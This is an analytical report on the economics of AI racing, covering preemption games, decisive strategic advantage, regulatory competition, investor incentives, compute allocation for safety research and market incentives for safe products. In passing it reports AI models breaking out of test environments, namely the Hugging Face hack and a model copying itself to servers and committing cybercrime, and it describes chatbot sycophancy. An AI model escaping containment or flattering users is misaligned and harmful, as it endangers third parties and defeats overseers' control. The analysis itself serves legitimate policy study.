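*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic. In its model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, and if its system is safe, it wins the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

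Suppose the investment costs 10, the prize is worth 20, the system is 80% likely to be safe and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. The other state expects −20, because it bears the same risk without any chance of the prize. Being first is better, so both hurry, although each would get 0 if neither deployed. If each state loses 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the first expects −194 and the other −200, so the difference is still 6.

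In this example, deploying first beats coming second whenever the prize is above 12.5. Deployment is worth its risks only when the prize is above 37.5, or 262.5 for the larger catastrophe. The range in between is the paper's "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. That would make the payoff from waiting 0 instead of −20, and the state would hold back if the prize were below 37.5.

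Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. The worse a state thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to deploy before a less careful rival does. If it believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, it will deploy for a prize as small as 6.25, half the previous threshold.

All this depends on the −20, and so on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that once a race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. It contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are also in the middle of a race, and they stop because stopping influences their rival.

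If you have even a small influence on your rival, a worse catastrophe becomes a stronger deterrent, as common sense suggests. Suppose the rival will also wait with probability q if you do. Waiting then has an expected value of −20 × (1 − q), which is better than −14 if q is above 30%. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, waiting is better once q is above 3%. The "suicide region" describes competitors who are almost certain that nothing they do will change their rival's behaviour.

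### Why information makes one race safer and another more dangerous

In the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing everyone's capability raises the risk of disaster, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hiding capability makes restraint harder to sustain. The results are compatible because competitors use the information differently. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a leader with a close rival can protect its position only by taking less care, and the rival cannot promise to hold back in return. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond, so each has a reason not to speed up.

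A published test result may have both effects. Google can learn from it how close OpenAI is, which may encourage Google to cut a corner, and whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much time is left to respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure early in a race, because a state that knows its rival is years from AGI can afford to wait. Near the end, a state that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. This last stretch resembles the one-shot race, but it exists only if there is a finish after which the loser can no longer respond.

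### Could a lead be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for such a finish before attacking it. It rests on four premises:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it can turn it into economic and then military superiority, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A hostile state with that advantage could end other countries' independence for good.
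4. A rival is racing, or is likely to start.

The argument for racing is stronger if AI takes over AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become enormous. Slowing down might also do little for safety, since researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying the most powerful systems and may need those systems' help. Even a modest chance of permanent subjection might justify large risks, so a defender of racing doesn't have to think a decisive advantage is likely.

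Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

Their first objections concern the danger. Making AI do what its developers intend would not prevent its misuse, a preventive war, or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Much safety research tests whether a system is too dangerous to use, which helps only if the developer can stop. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. For these reasons they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone (4) beats mutual restraint (3), and a mutual race (1) beats being the only one to hold back (0). The more important question is whether racing alone is really worth 4, which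 depends on the decisive advantage.

They doubt it for several reasons. A state might need to be fifteen generations of AI ahead, not one, to dominate a rival that also has advanced AI. A rival could steal the leading model, since AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would stop the most capable states. The rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centres. And if AI improved quickly enough to create a huge lead, its owner might lose control of it, in which case no state would have the advantage.

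Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that superintelligence could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues leave the question open and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

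Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint. A state then never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way against a restrained rival and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. For restraint to be the better choice against a restrained rival, racing alone must be worth less than mutual restraint, and they argue that cooperation would bring further benefits. If racing alone were worth 2.5, the game would be a trust dilemma, and a state should hold back if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would. They add that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That is plausible if the rival can see the restraint, but a government that suspects a secret project has little reason to believe that the other side is holding back.

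Defenders of racing can also reply that AI might improve cybersecurity enough to prevent theft, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede. A stolen model would soon be out of date if the leader's AI kept improving itself, and the thief would need enough chips to run it. The argument from theft also weakens one case for caution, because Amodei wants democracies to use their lead as time for safety work, and they wouldn't have that time if a rival could steal the lead. The objection about losing control is harder to answer, since the rapid self-improvement that would make a small lead decisive would also make AI hard to control. Defenders have to argue that the leader could go fast enough to stay ahead and still slow down before the most dangerous stage.

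A belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is unlikely for now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take such a risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Beliefs also affect whether states race. In the two-state model, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 1.6 if the states believe the winner takes everything, but 0.8 is enough if they believe the loser keeps 30% of the prize.

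## Models of competition for investment and for computing power

Before a laboratory can race to build anything, it needs money, chips and somewhere to put them. The competitions for these inputs meet the five conditions for racing pressure only in part:

| Condition | Governments courting companies | Companies courting investors | Competition for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on being ahead | Yes, for each new site | If investors expect the lead to last | Yes, while chips are short |
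| Safety costs position | Only if strict rules drive companies away | If it delays results that investors can see | Not in getting chips, but safety work uses them |
| Much of the harm falls on others, or comes later | Yes for a catastrophe, no for a data centre's noise | Yes, beyond what investors have put in | Yes, once the chips are in use |
| Whoever awards the prize does not reward safety | Mostly true of companies choosing a site | Depends on what an accident would cost investors | Mostly true of chip sellers |
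| Falling behind cannot be made good | No, there will be other sites | No, unless money is about to run out | Partly, because orders run years ahead |

### How governments compete for companies

Governments can compete for a company's jobs and tax revenue by offering it lower taxes or weaker rules. Economists have long argued about whether this competition makes rules too weak. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models local governments that each set a tax on capital and a standard for the local environment, and that want more capital because it raises wages. Competition does no harm in the paper's main case, where all the workers in a region are alike and the majority decides. Each government sets the tax at zero and tightens its standard until a slightly cleaner environment would cost more than residents are willing to pay for it.

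This happens because capital can move, so its owners insist on the same return everywhere. The last dollar of capital a region attracts adds no more to local output than its owners take out in returns. Residents gain nothing from one more dollar, so they have no reason to accept dirtier air to attract it. A tax on capital gives them a reason, because each extra dollar then also brings in revenue.

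Suppose a safety rule for AI companies is worth $10 million a year to a region's residents, but costs them $8 million in lower wages and drives $100 million of capital to other regions. If the region doesn't tax capital, it gains $2 million a year by adopting the rule. If it taxes capital at 5%, it also loses $5 million in revenue. Adopting the rule would then leave it $3 million worse off, so it rejects the rule. But the other regions would have collected that $5 million, so the country as a whole would have gained $2 million. In what economists call a *race to the bottom*, every region rejects the rule for this reason, and each misses the $2 million it would have gained if all of them had adopted it and capital had no laxer region to move to.

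Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, explains that for competition to be harmless, regions must also be too small to affect the national market for capital, not try to outmanoeuvre particular neighbours, and be able to charge residents and companies separately for the services each receives. In models without these assumptions, regions usually set rules that are too weak. But Oates thinks the size of this effect is what matters, because a common rule has costs too. One study he reviews estimated that uniform American drinking water standards left households on the smallest water systems worse off by $650 or more a year.

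A data centre's noise bothers its neighbours, but a loss of control over AI could hurt people anywhere, as greenhouse gases do. California has about half a percent of the world's population, so a state government that counted only harm to Californians would ignore more than 99% of a worldwide catastrophe, even if no company could leave the state. Ending the race to the bottom would therefore not be enough to give California the right incentive.

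The American record on pollution is mixed. By 1956, 14 years before Congress ordered national air quality standards, the country already had 82 local programmes to control air pollution. Oates also cites a study in which states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours became stricter, but did not spend less when their neighbours were lax. He concluded that the evidence pointed, if anything, to a race to the top. More recently, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods) examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and found that states responded more to laxer states than to stricter ones, as a race to the bottom predicts. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) found that competition between states helped to spread laws that forbid state agencies to go beyond federal standards. The findings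 may differ because voters notice a spending cut more easily than a missed inspection, so a state that wants to please companies may keep its rules and enforce them less.

### Would a laboratory move to escape safety rules?

A strict rule weakens a region's position only if it makes companies leave. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. Factories do seem to respond to rules this way. Early studies found almost no effect, but later ones with better data found large effects. In one that Oates cites, new plants in polluting industries opened 26% to 45% more often in areas that already met federal air standards, where they could expect less scrutiny.

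A laboratory can respond without moving its headquarters by training its models in a data centre far from its staff. OpenAI told a British government consultation on copyright that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". A rule that applied only to training within a region's borders might therefore push some training out. A rule that applies to sales is much harder to escape. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, so a laboratory that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to comply or give up its European customers.

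European rules therefore protect users in Paris even when an American company built the model. But a rule about sales may not cover what a laboratory does with a model before selling it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Such an accident can endanger people who are not customers, and the rules where they live may not protect them.

California's SB 53, the state's main law on frontier models, provides little evidence about whether laboratories would leave over safety rules, because its requirements are unlikely to make a company move. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the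 Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". A company about to leave because of safety rules would be unlikely to ask for this, though the request would also make sense if OpenAI wanted its rivals to face the same requirements. Companies might respond differently to a rule that delayed every model by three months.

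Companies can also get weaker rules without moving. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. A threat to leave may help such lobbying even if the company wouldn't carry it out. In a survey that Oates cites, 88% of state environmental officials said that concern about where industry would locate affected their state's decisions.

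Strict rules sometimes spread instead. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines whether the EU's rules on AI will do so. Companies may follow them everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions of a product, or other governments may copy them. If complying in the rest of the world, where nothing requires it, costs a company 3 and maintaining a separate version costs 5, the company will sell the strict version everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby for similar rules abroad, so that its competitors there have to comply too. Cars are the classic case. Carmakers don't want to build a different variant for each US state, and the emissions standards that California introduced in 1967 became the basis for federal ones.

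*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* calls it plausible, though far from certain, that other governments will copy at least parts of the EU's rules. The EU's influence abroad should be stronger for safety testing than for restrictions on particular features. A laboratory that has tested a model thoroughly for one market has tested it for all of them, so it saves little by being careless elsewhere, whereas it can easily switch a feature off in a single country. Within the United States, copying has arguably begun, since American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on frontier models in New York and Illinois as well as California. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to matter in other countries too.

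Competition between governments puts pressure on rules, and only indirectly affects how careful laboratories are. It matters most when laboratories are already racing for another reason, because the remedy is then a rule that applies to all of them, and the governments that could impose one are afraid to.

### What investors reward

Whether investors want a company to be careful depends on how much of the damage from an accident they would have to pay for. For example, a company might be worth $100 billion if it is careful. Hurrying could give it a visible lead that raises its value to $120 billion, but with a 10% chance of an accident that bankrupts it and does $1,000 billion of damage to other people. Its shares would then be worth 0.9 × 120 = $108 billion on average, so shareholders would prefer hurrying. On average, they would gain $8 billion and everyone else would lose $100 billion.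 This is possible because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they have invested.

If the chance of an accident is 20%, the shares are worth only $96 billion and the same shareholders prefer care. In this example, their preference changes at about 17%. Investors thus penalize a risk to the company itself, but once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, it makes no difference to them whether the total is $200 billion or $2,000 billion.

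A lead raises the value of a company's shares when investors expect lasting profits from it or take it as a sign of talent they can't observe directly. Investors can see test scores within hours of a release, but they seldom know which safety tests the company skipped, and they may have sold their shares before anything goes wrong. So they are more likely to reward care if they hold their shares for a long time, if outsiders inspect the company and publish what they find, or if an accident would quickly drive away customers.

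Investors who own shares in several laboratories have less to gain from a race. Suppose the first company takes its extra $20 billion from a rival that was also worth $100 billion, and the rival keeps its full value if the first company has an accident. Someone who owned both companies would have $200 billion if both were careful. If the first hurried, the owner would have $200 billion without an accident and $100 billion with one, or $190 billion on average. This owner would prefer care, although the first company's shareholders were willing to take the same 10% risk. In the basic race model, this preference corresponds to low enmity. However, an investor with a small stake in each laboratory may have no say in how either is run.

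Anthropic addresses both kinds of investor in its share prospectus. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the company's description of itself as "first and foremost a research lab" that gives priority to frontier research. Anthropic also discloses that it has delayed releases and limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. A company has legal reasons to disclose such delays and limits, so the prospectus does not show that investors like them. But a delay that shareholders expected when they bought their shares should hurt the share price less than one that surprises them.

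A company about to run out of money can't wait for investors to give it another chance. It may need to show them a success within months, and its competition for capital is then much more like the basic race.

### Scarce chips and money already spent

Chips are scarce when companies want more of them at the going price than manufacturers can supply. Each chip that goes to OpenAI is then one that Anthropic can't have. Anthropic reports in its prospectus that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply, and that it obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A laboratory that turns down an offer of chips may lose them to a rival for years, so it has a reason to order more than it is sure to need.

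Money that a company has committed and cannot recover is *sunk*. Sunk costs make a pause more expensive, although in principle they should not affect a decision, because the company pays them whatever it does next. Suppose a month of research is worth $1 billion to a laboratory and needs chips that rent for $800 million. A laboratory that rents by the month saves the rent when it pauses, so the pause costs it $200 million. For a laboratory that has already committed to the rent, the pause costs the full $1 billion, five times as much.

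The laboratory can recover some of this if it has another use for the chips. If customers would pay $700 million for a month of them, the pause costs $300 million. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers, though it warns investors that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

A laboratory that had already spent heavily would be reluctant to stop even if it had no rivals, so competition for compute affects safety mainly through how much compute laboratories get and how they divide it.

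### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A laboratory with more compute can afford more safety research, but it can also build something more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out which effect is larger. In their model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer's performance is compared with its rivals', the more likely it is to win a prize of 1. In a disaster nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Compute produces performance, p, and safety, s, according to two formulas:

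p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponents α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute, so if α is 0.5, a developer must quadruple its safety compute to double its safety. The odds against the developer causing a disaster are s to 1, so s = 9 means a 10% risk.

The remaining number, θ (theta), represents the *safety tax*. This term usually means how much more it takes to build a system that does what its developers intend than an equally capable one that does not. Here it measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 2, doubling performance cuts safety to a quarter. θ can also be negative, for example if customers judge a self-driving car's performance partly by how safe it is.

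Suppose compute becomes cheap enough for a developer to double both the amount it uses for safety and the amount it uses for performance. The extra safety compute multiplies s by 2^α, and the extra performance compute multiplies it by 2^(−θβ). Safety therefore improves if α is greater than θβ, which means θ is below α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it. Cheaper compute then lowers the risk of disaster if θ is below α/β and raises it if θ is above.

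For two developers with α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1. Suppose each would lose the equivalent of half a prize in a disaster, and their combined risk of causing one starts at 19%. In the model, halving the price of compute then reduces the risk to about 17% if θ is 0.5, and raises it to about 20% if θ is 2. The changes are small because the developers partly offset them by moving compute towards safety when the danger grows and towards performance when it shrinks.

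Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study which found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scaled similarly as language models grew, which is consistent with a low θ. But we can infer little from a model's politeness about whether it would break out of a test environment, a danger that probably grows with capability.

### A laboratory that doubles its compute

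A laboratory can also divide its new compute badly. Take one with 100 units of research compute, of which 10 go to safety and 90 to performance, and a 10% risk of causing a disaster. It then doubles its research compute to 200 units. If safety keeps its 10% share, it gets 20 units. If the laboratory is in a hurry and leaves safety with the 10 units it had, safety's share falls to 5%. With α = β = 0.5, the formulas give these risks:

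| Safety tax, θ | Before doubling | After, with safety's share still 10% | After, with safety's share squeezed to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 13.6% | 19.0% |

The squeezed laboratory uses as much compute for safety as it did before, but its risk rises in every row because it has more than doubled the compute that makes its models powerful. If θ is 2, keeping safety's share of compute constant isn't enough either. The laboratory would have to use 34 of its 200 units, or 17%, for safety to keep the risk at 10%.

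Gan's allocation model predicts a worse outcome when shares stay constant. In its main version, the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, while doubling the compute for capability research makes that research about 41% faster. A laboratory that doubles its compute and keeps its shares constant therefore learns as much about safety each month as before but spends less time at each level of capability, so it gains only about 71% as much safety knowledge for each step forward in capability. If safety's share is halved and capability research keeps its share, the figure is about 60%.

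### Cheaper compute for one developer

Whoever sells or subsidises compute can also favour one developer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough discount for a single developer brings the risk of disaster close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete seriously, so it can win easily and spend its cheap compute on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted ever better performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it even without competition.

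A smaller discount can do harm. If the safety tax is fairly high, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on the leader. If the safety tax is low, it may be better to help the weaker developer, which would otherwise cut corners as it fell behind. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy when the safety tax is very high is to offer no discount. An export control also changes the gap between developers, by making compute more expensive for one side. By the same logic, it could allow the leader to be more careful while giving the laggard a reason to be less careful.

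The discount should go to the developer that worries more about safety if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the more worried developer simply expects to lose more from a disaster, helping it often makes things worse. The less worried rival cuts corners to keep up, and it cuts more than the worried developer would have if it had been behind. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and they do not present them as proven.

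### Who gives up compute for safety research

The developers in that model have no customers while they race. Gan adds customers, and the compute that serves them could also be moved to safety. The allocation paper starts from the same scenario as Gan's racing model, with a 75% risk of catastrophe and 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. But it models only one laboratory, and a regulator decides how that laboratory divides its compute. The paper represents pressure from rivals by limiting any delay to 12 months.

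If the extra safety compute comes from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but every advance in capability arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and frees its chips for other uses. Halving capability research, for example, delays the end by 4.1 months.

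As in the racing model, delay gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the danger at each level of capability. With Gan's numbers, the extra time outweighs the prolonged danger, so taking compute from capability research removes about 25% more of the danger than taking the same amount from customers. Taking it from customers removes more if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, for example a tenth as productive.

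Gan compares the two sources by how much danger each removes for a given loss of services:

| When the takeoff period ends, customers can use | Compute from customers | Compute from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the compute that research no longer needs | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| None of it | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Delay is expensive in the first case because customers are waiting for a large amount of extra compute, whereas in the second they are waiting only for better models.

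Rationing customers can reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, even with no delay to capability. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, safety's share of compute can rise from 5% to almost 15%, and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. The same sacrifice reduces the risk to 51% if the laboratory does most of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returning to 5% by the time it is halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety research protects against everything that comes later, and it takes less from customers because the laboratory's models are still weaker and its stock of chips is smaller.

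Whether taking compute from capability research or from customers involves the smaller loss also depends on how much compute already goes to research. With the same 11.5% sacrifice, taking it from capability research involves the smaller loss in every case once that research's share exceeds 64%. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of this went to free users and internal work, so the research share could be below 64%, but Gan concludes that on these accounts extra safety compute should come from capability research. The conclusion is sensitive to how one values customer services. If their value rose in proportion to the compute behind them, instead of with its square root, taking compute from customers would involve the smaller loss in both rows of the table.

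A laboratory with rivals has reasons to choose differently. If it rations customers, it loses revenue and perhaps some of the customers, but it keeps its place in the capability competition, which it would lose by slowing capability research. Gan infers from the prospectus that Anthropic already sells less compute than its customers would buy, so it must value a chip used in research above what the chip would earn from them, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals. A laboratory with those priorities will look for safety compute almost anywhere except in capability research, and may decide to do without that compute.

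A regulator could set a minimum share for safety, but would have trouble checking whether laboratories met it. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute relies on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a laboratory under pressure would have an incentive to count all of it as safety.

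## Models of competition for users and of national adoption

A laboratory that delays a model for safety work may lose customers to a rival, but it may also win customers with a product that makes fewer mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on what customers can see and on who gets hurt. Countries that want to spread AI through their own economies have much less to lose by being late. The two kinds of adoption competition therefore meet the five conditions for racing pressure to different degrees:

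| Condition | Companies competing for users | Countries spreading AI at home | Countries supplying AI to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on being ahead | If lost customers are hard to win back | Only slightly | Yes, where buyers settle on one supplier |
| Safety costs position | If testing delays a release | Rarely, since accidents also slow adoption | If it delays sales or raises prices |
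| Much of the harm falls on others, or comes later | Depends on the harm | Mostly no, since most accidents are local | Often, on people in the buying country |
| Whoever awards the prize does not reward safety | True of harms that customers don't see or bear | Mostly no, since voters and patients object to accidents | Depends on the buyers |
| Falling behind cannot be made good | Only if switching is costly | No | Partly, once standards settle |

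### When rivalry makes products safer

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their own products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this suffers a loss of reputation or pays a penalty. Customers' dislike of unsafe products enters the model only through these costs. The decisions come in this order:

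1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of its extra sales come from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the earlier example of laboratories A and B, a similar transfer, half of a contract, was a reason to hurry. It has the opposite effect here because safety makes an agency's product cheaper to run and never delays it.

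The table below applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), assuming that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

| Safety data behind each product | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the amount that maximises industry profit | 29% more | 91% more |
| Compared with the amount that maximises profit plus consumers' gains from buying | 6% less | 9% more |
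| Compared with a market of two agencies | – | 20% less |

So more competition does not necessarily make products safer in absolute terms. When five agencies compete instead of two, each sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider's incentive is usually weaker. Suppose $1 million of extra training would save each of ten agencies $150,000. The industry would gain $500,000, but the provider has to pay for the training before it negotiates fees. If it then gets half of each agency's saving, it recovers only $750,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it jointly, but each negotiates alone. The provider may overspend if it has strong bargaining power and the agencies compete so fiercely that they leave all the safety training to it.

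Tsoy also works out what regulators could do, assuming that they can enforce their rules perfectly:

| Intervention | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for the agencies' products | Rises if the minimum is above what they already do | Agencies may stop using AI |
| Minimum safety for the provider's model | Rises only if the minimum is above what the two sides' training would have achieved together | The provider may leave the market |
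| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if they go to the agencies, or to the provider where it does all the training | Costs public money |
| Moving existing liability from agencies to the provider | None | The provider charges higher fees |
| Adding new liability for the provider | Rises if training can prevent most accidents, but may otherwise fall | Lower profits |

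The second row is the least obvious. If the provider's training is worth 40 units of safety to each agency and the agency adds 60, a rule that makes the provider supply 70 leads the agency to cut its own training to 30, so the total stays at 100. The rule still saves money, because the provider trains the model once for everybody.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one general-purpose developer that supplies one specialist firm. A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both firms can make it safer and leave both better off. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. Both papers give regulators some reason to include the developer in safety rules.

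Tsoy's results give little evidence on whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes them careful. The rivals in the model are the agencies, and the accidents are small errors that more training data would reduce, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that no agency can use AI to drive the others out of business. In an extension with several providers and switching costs for their customers, safety spending stays the same and only the fees fall.

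### Harms that customers notice and harms to strangers

Adding a release date changes the result. Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that books travel. Another month of testing would cost it $1 million, and customers worth $2 million would go to a rival that launches in the meantime. The assistant may have one of two faults, either of which would do $10 million of harm if the company skipped the test:

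- It books the wrong flights. Customers complain in reviews, and the company loses $10 million in sales.
- It helps criminals to defraud people who have never used it. Customers have no reason to leave, and victims can trace only a fifth of the harm to the assistant, so the company expects to pay $2 million in damages.

| | Wrong flights | Fraud against strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss if it skips the test | $10 million | $2 million |
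| Cost of the test without a rival | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the test with a rival | $3 million | $3 million |
| Does it test without a rival? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it test with a rival? | Yes | No |

Rivalry changes the decision only for the fraud. If a common rule made both companies test for a month, neither would lose customers to the other, and the test would again be worth its $1 million cost. If victims could trace less than a tenth of the harm, the company would skip the test even without a rival, which would be an externality without any racing pressure. Rivalry would also change the decision for a fault that hurts customers if so few of them noticed it that the company lost only $2 million in sales.

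*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic models of accidents and distinguishes harm to customers from harm to third parties in much the same way. A company that stopped its models from making up facts would gain a large advantage, so competition encourages that work. Competition does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because customers seldom see a benefit from the precautions. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits cybercrimes. The laboratory has not yet sold the model, so customers can't punish the laboratory by refusing to buy. Trout wants mandatory insurance for such risks and works for a company that underwrites AI, but the distinction doesn't depend on that proposal.

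AI can harm strangers without causing a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that can create intimate images of people without their consent. The price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to these victims.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares self-driving cars with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, it is fairly clear which company's car it was. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety contributed to both failures. But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the case doesn't show that customers alone would have punished the company. Harms are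 much harder to trace to a social media feed, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms.

Customers sometimes favor businesses for practices that harm other people. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more of the cars they tested, apparently because drivers whose cars failed went elsewhere. This helped the drivers but exposed other people to more pollution. An AI company may face similar pressure if its customers prefer models that refuse fewer requests.

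Users may also enjoy sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with them when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that this effect occurs over time. A user who finds friends more tiresome is unlikely to blame the chatbot, and so unlikely to switch to a less agreeable one. But the harm isn't uniform. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a sycophantic chatbot still made participants' choices converge on average.

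If the problem is that buyers can't judge a product, better information should help more than lower prices. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models two firms that adapt a provider's model and sell the results. In the model, policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always benefit consumers. Price competition reduces what a firm earns from each sale, which gives it less reason to improve its product, so policies that increase price competition benefit consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. The paper mentions DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but could not replace a human one. Published test results could expose such a product's failings, but they would give customers no selfish reason to avoid a model that harms only other people.

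### When an early lead in users lasts

How much a company loses by launching late depends on how long customers stay. Suppose each customer pays $100 a year. If half of the remaining customers leave each year, a new customer brings in $200 on average. If only a tenth leave, a new customer brings in $1,000. A delay that sends 10,000 customers to a rival costs $2 million in the first case and $10 million in the second, so the financial incentive to avoid the delay by skipping a test is five times as large.

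Ordinary users seem able to switch chatbots easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), users rated Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5, and they could switch by opening another browser tab. Chatbots also have weaker *network effects* than social networks, meaning that a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because other people use it. But attachment to a model can keep users from switching. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan, who called changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost" after users objected to losing an older OpenAI model. A personal agent that holds information about its user's habits and accounts may be even harder to replace.

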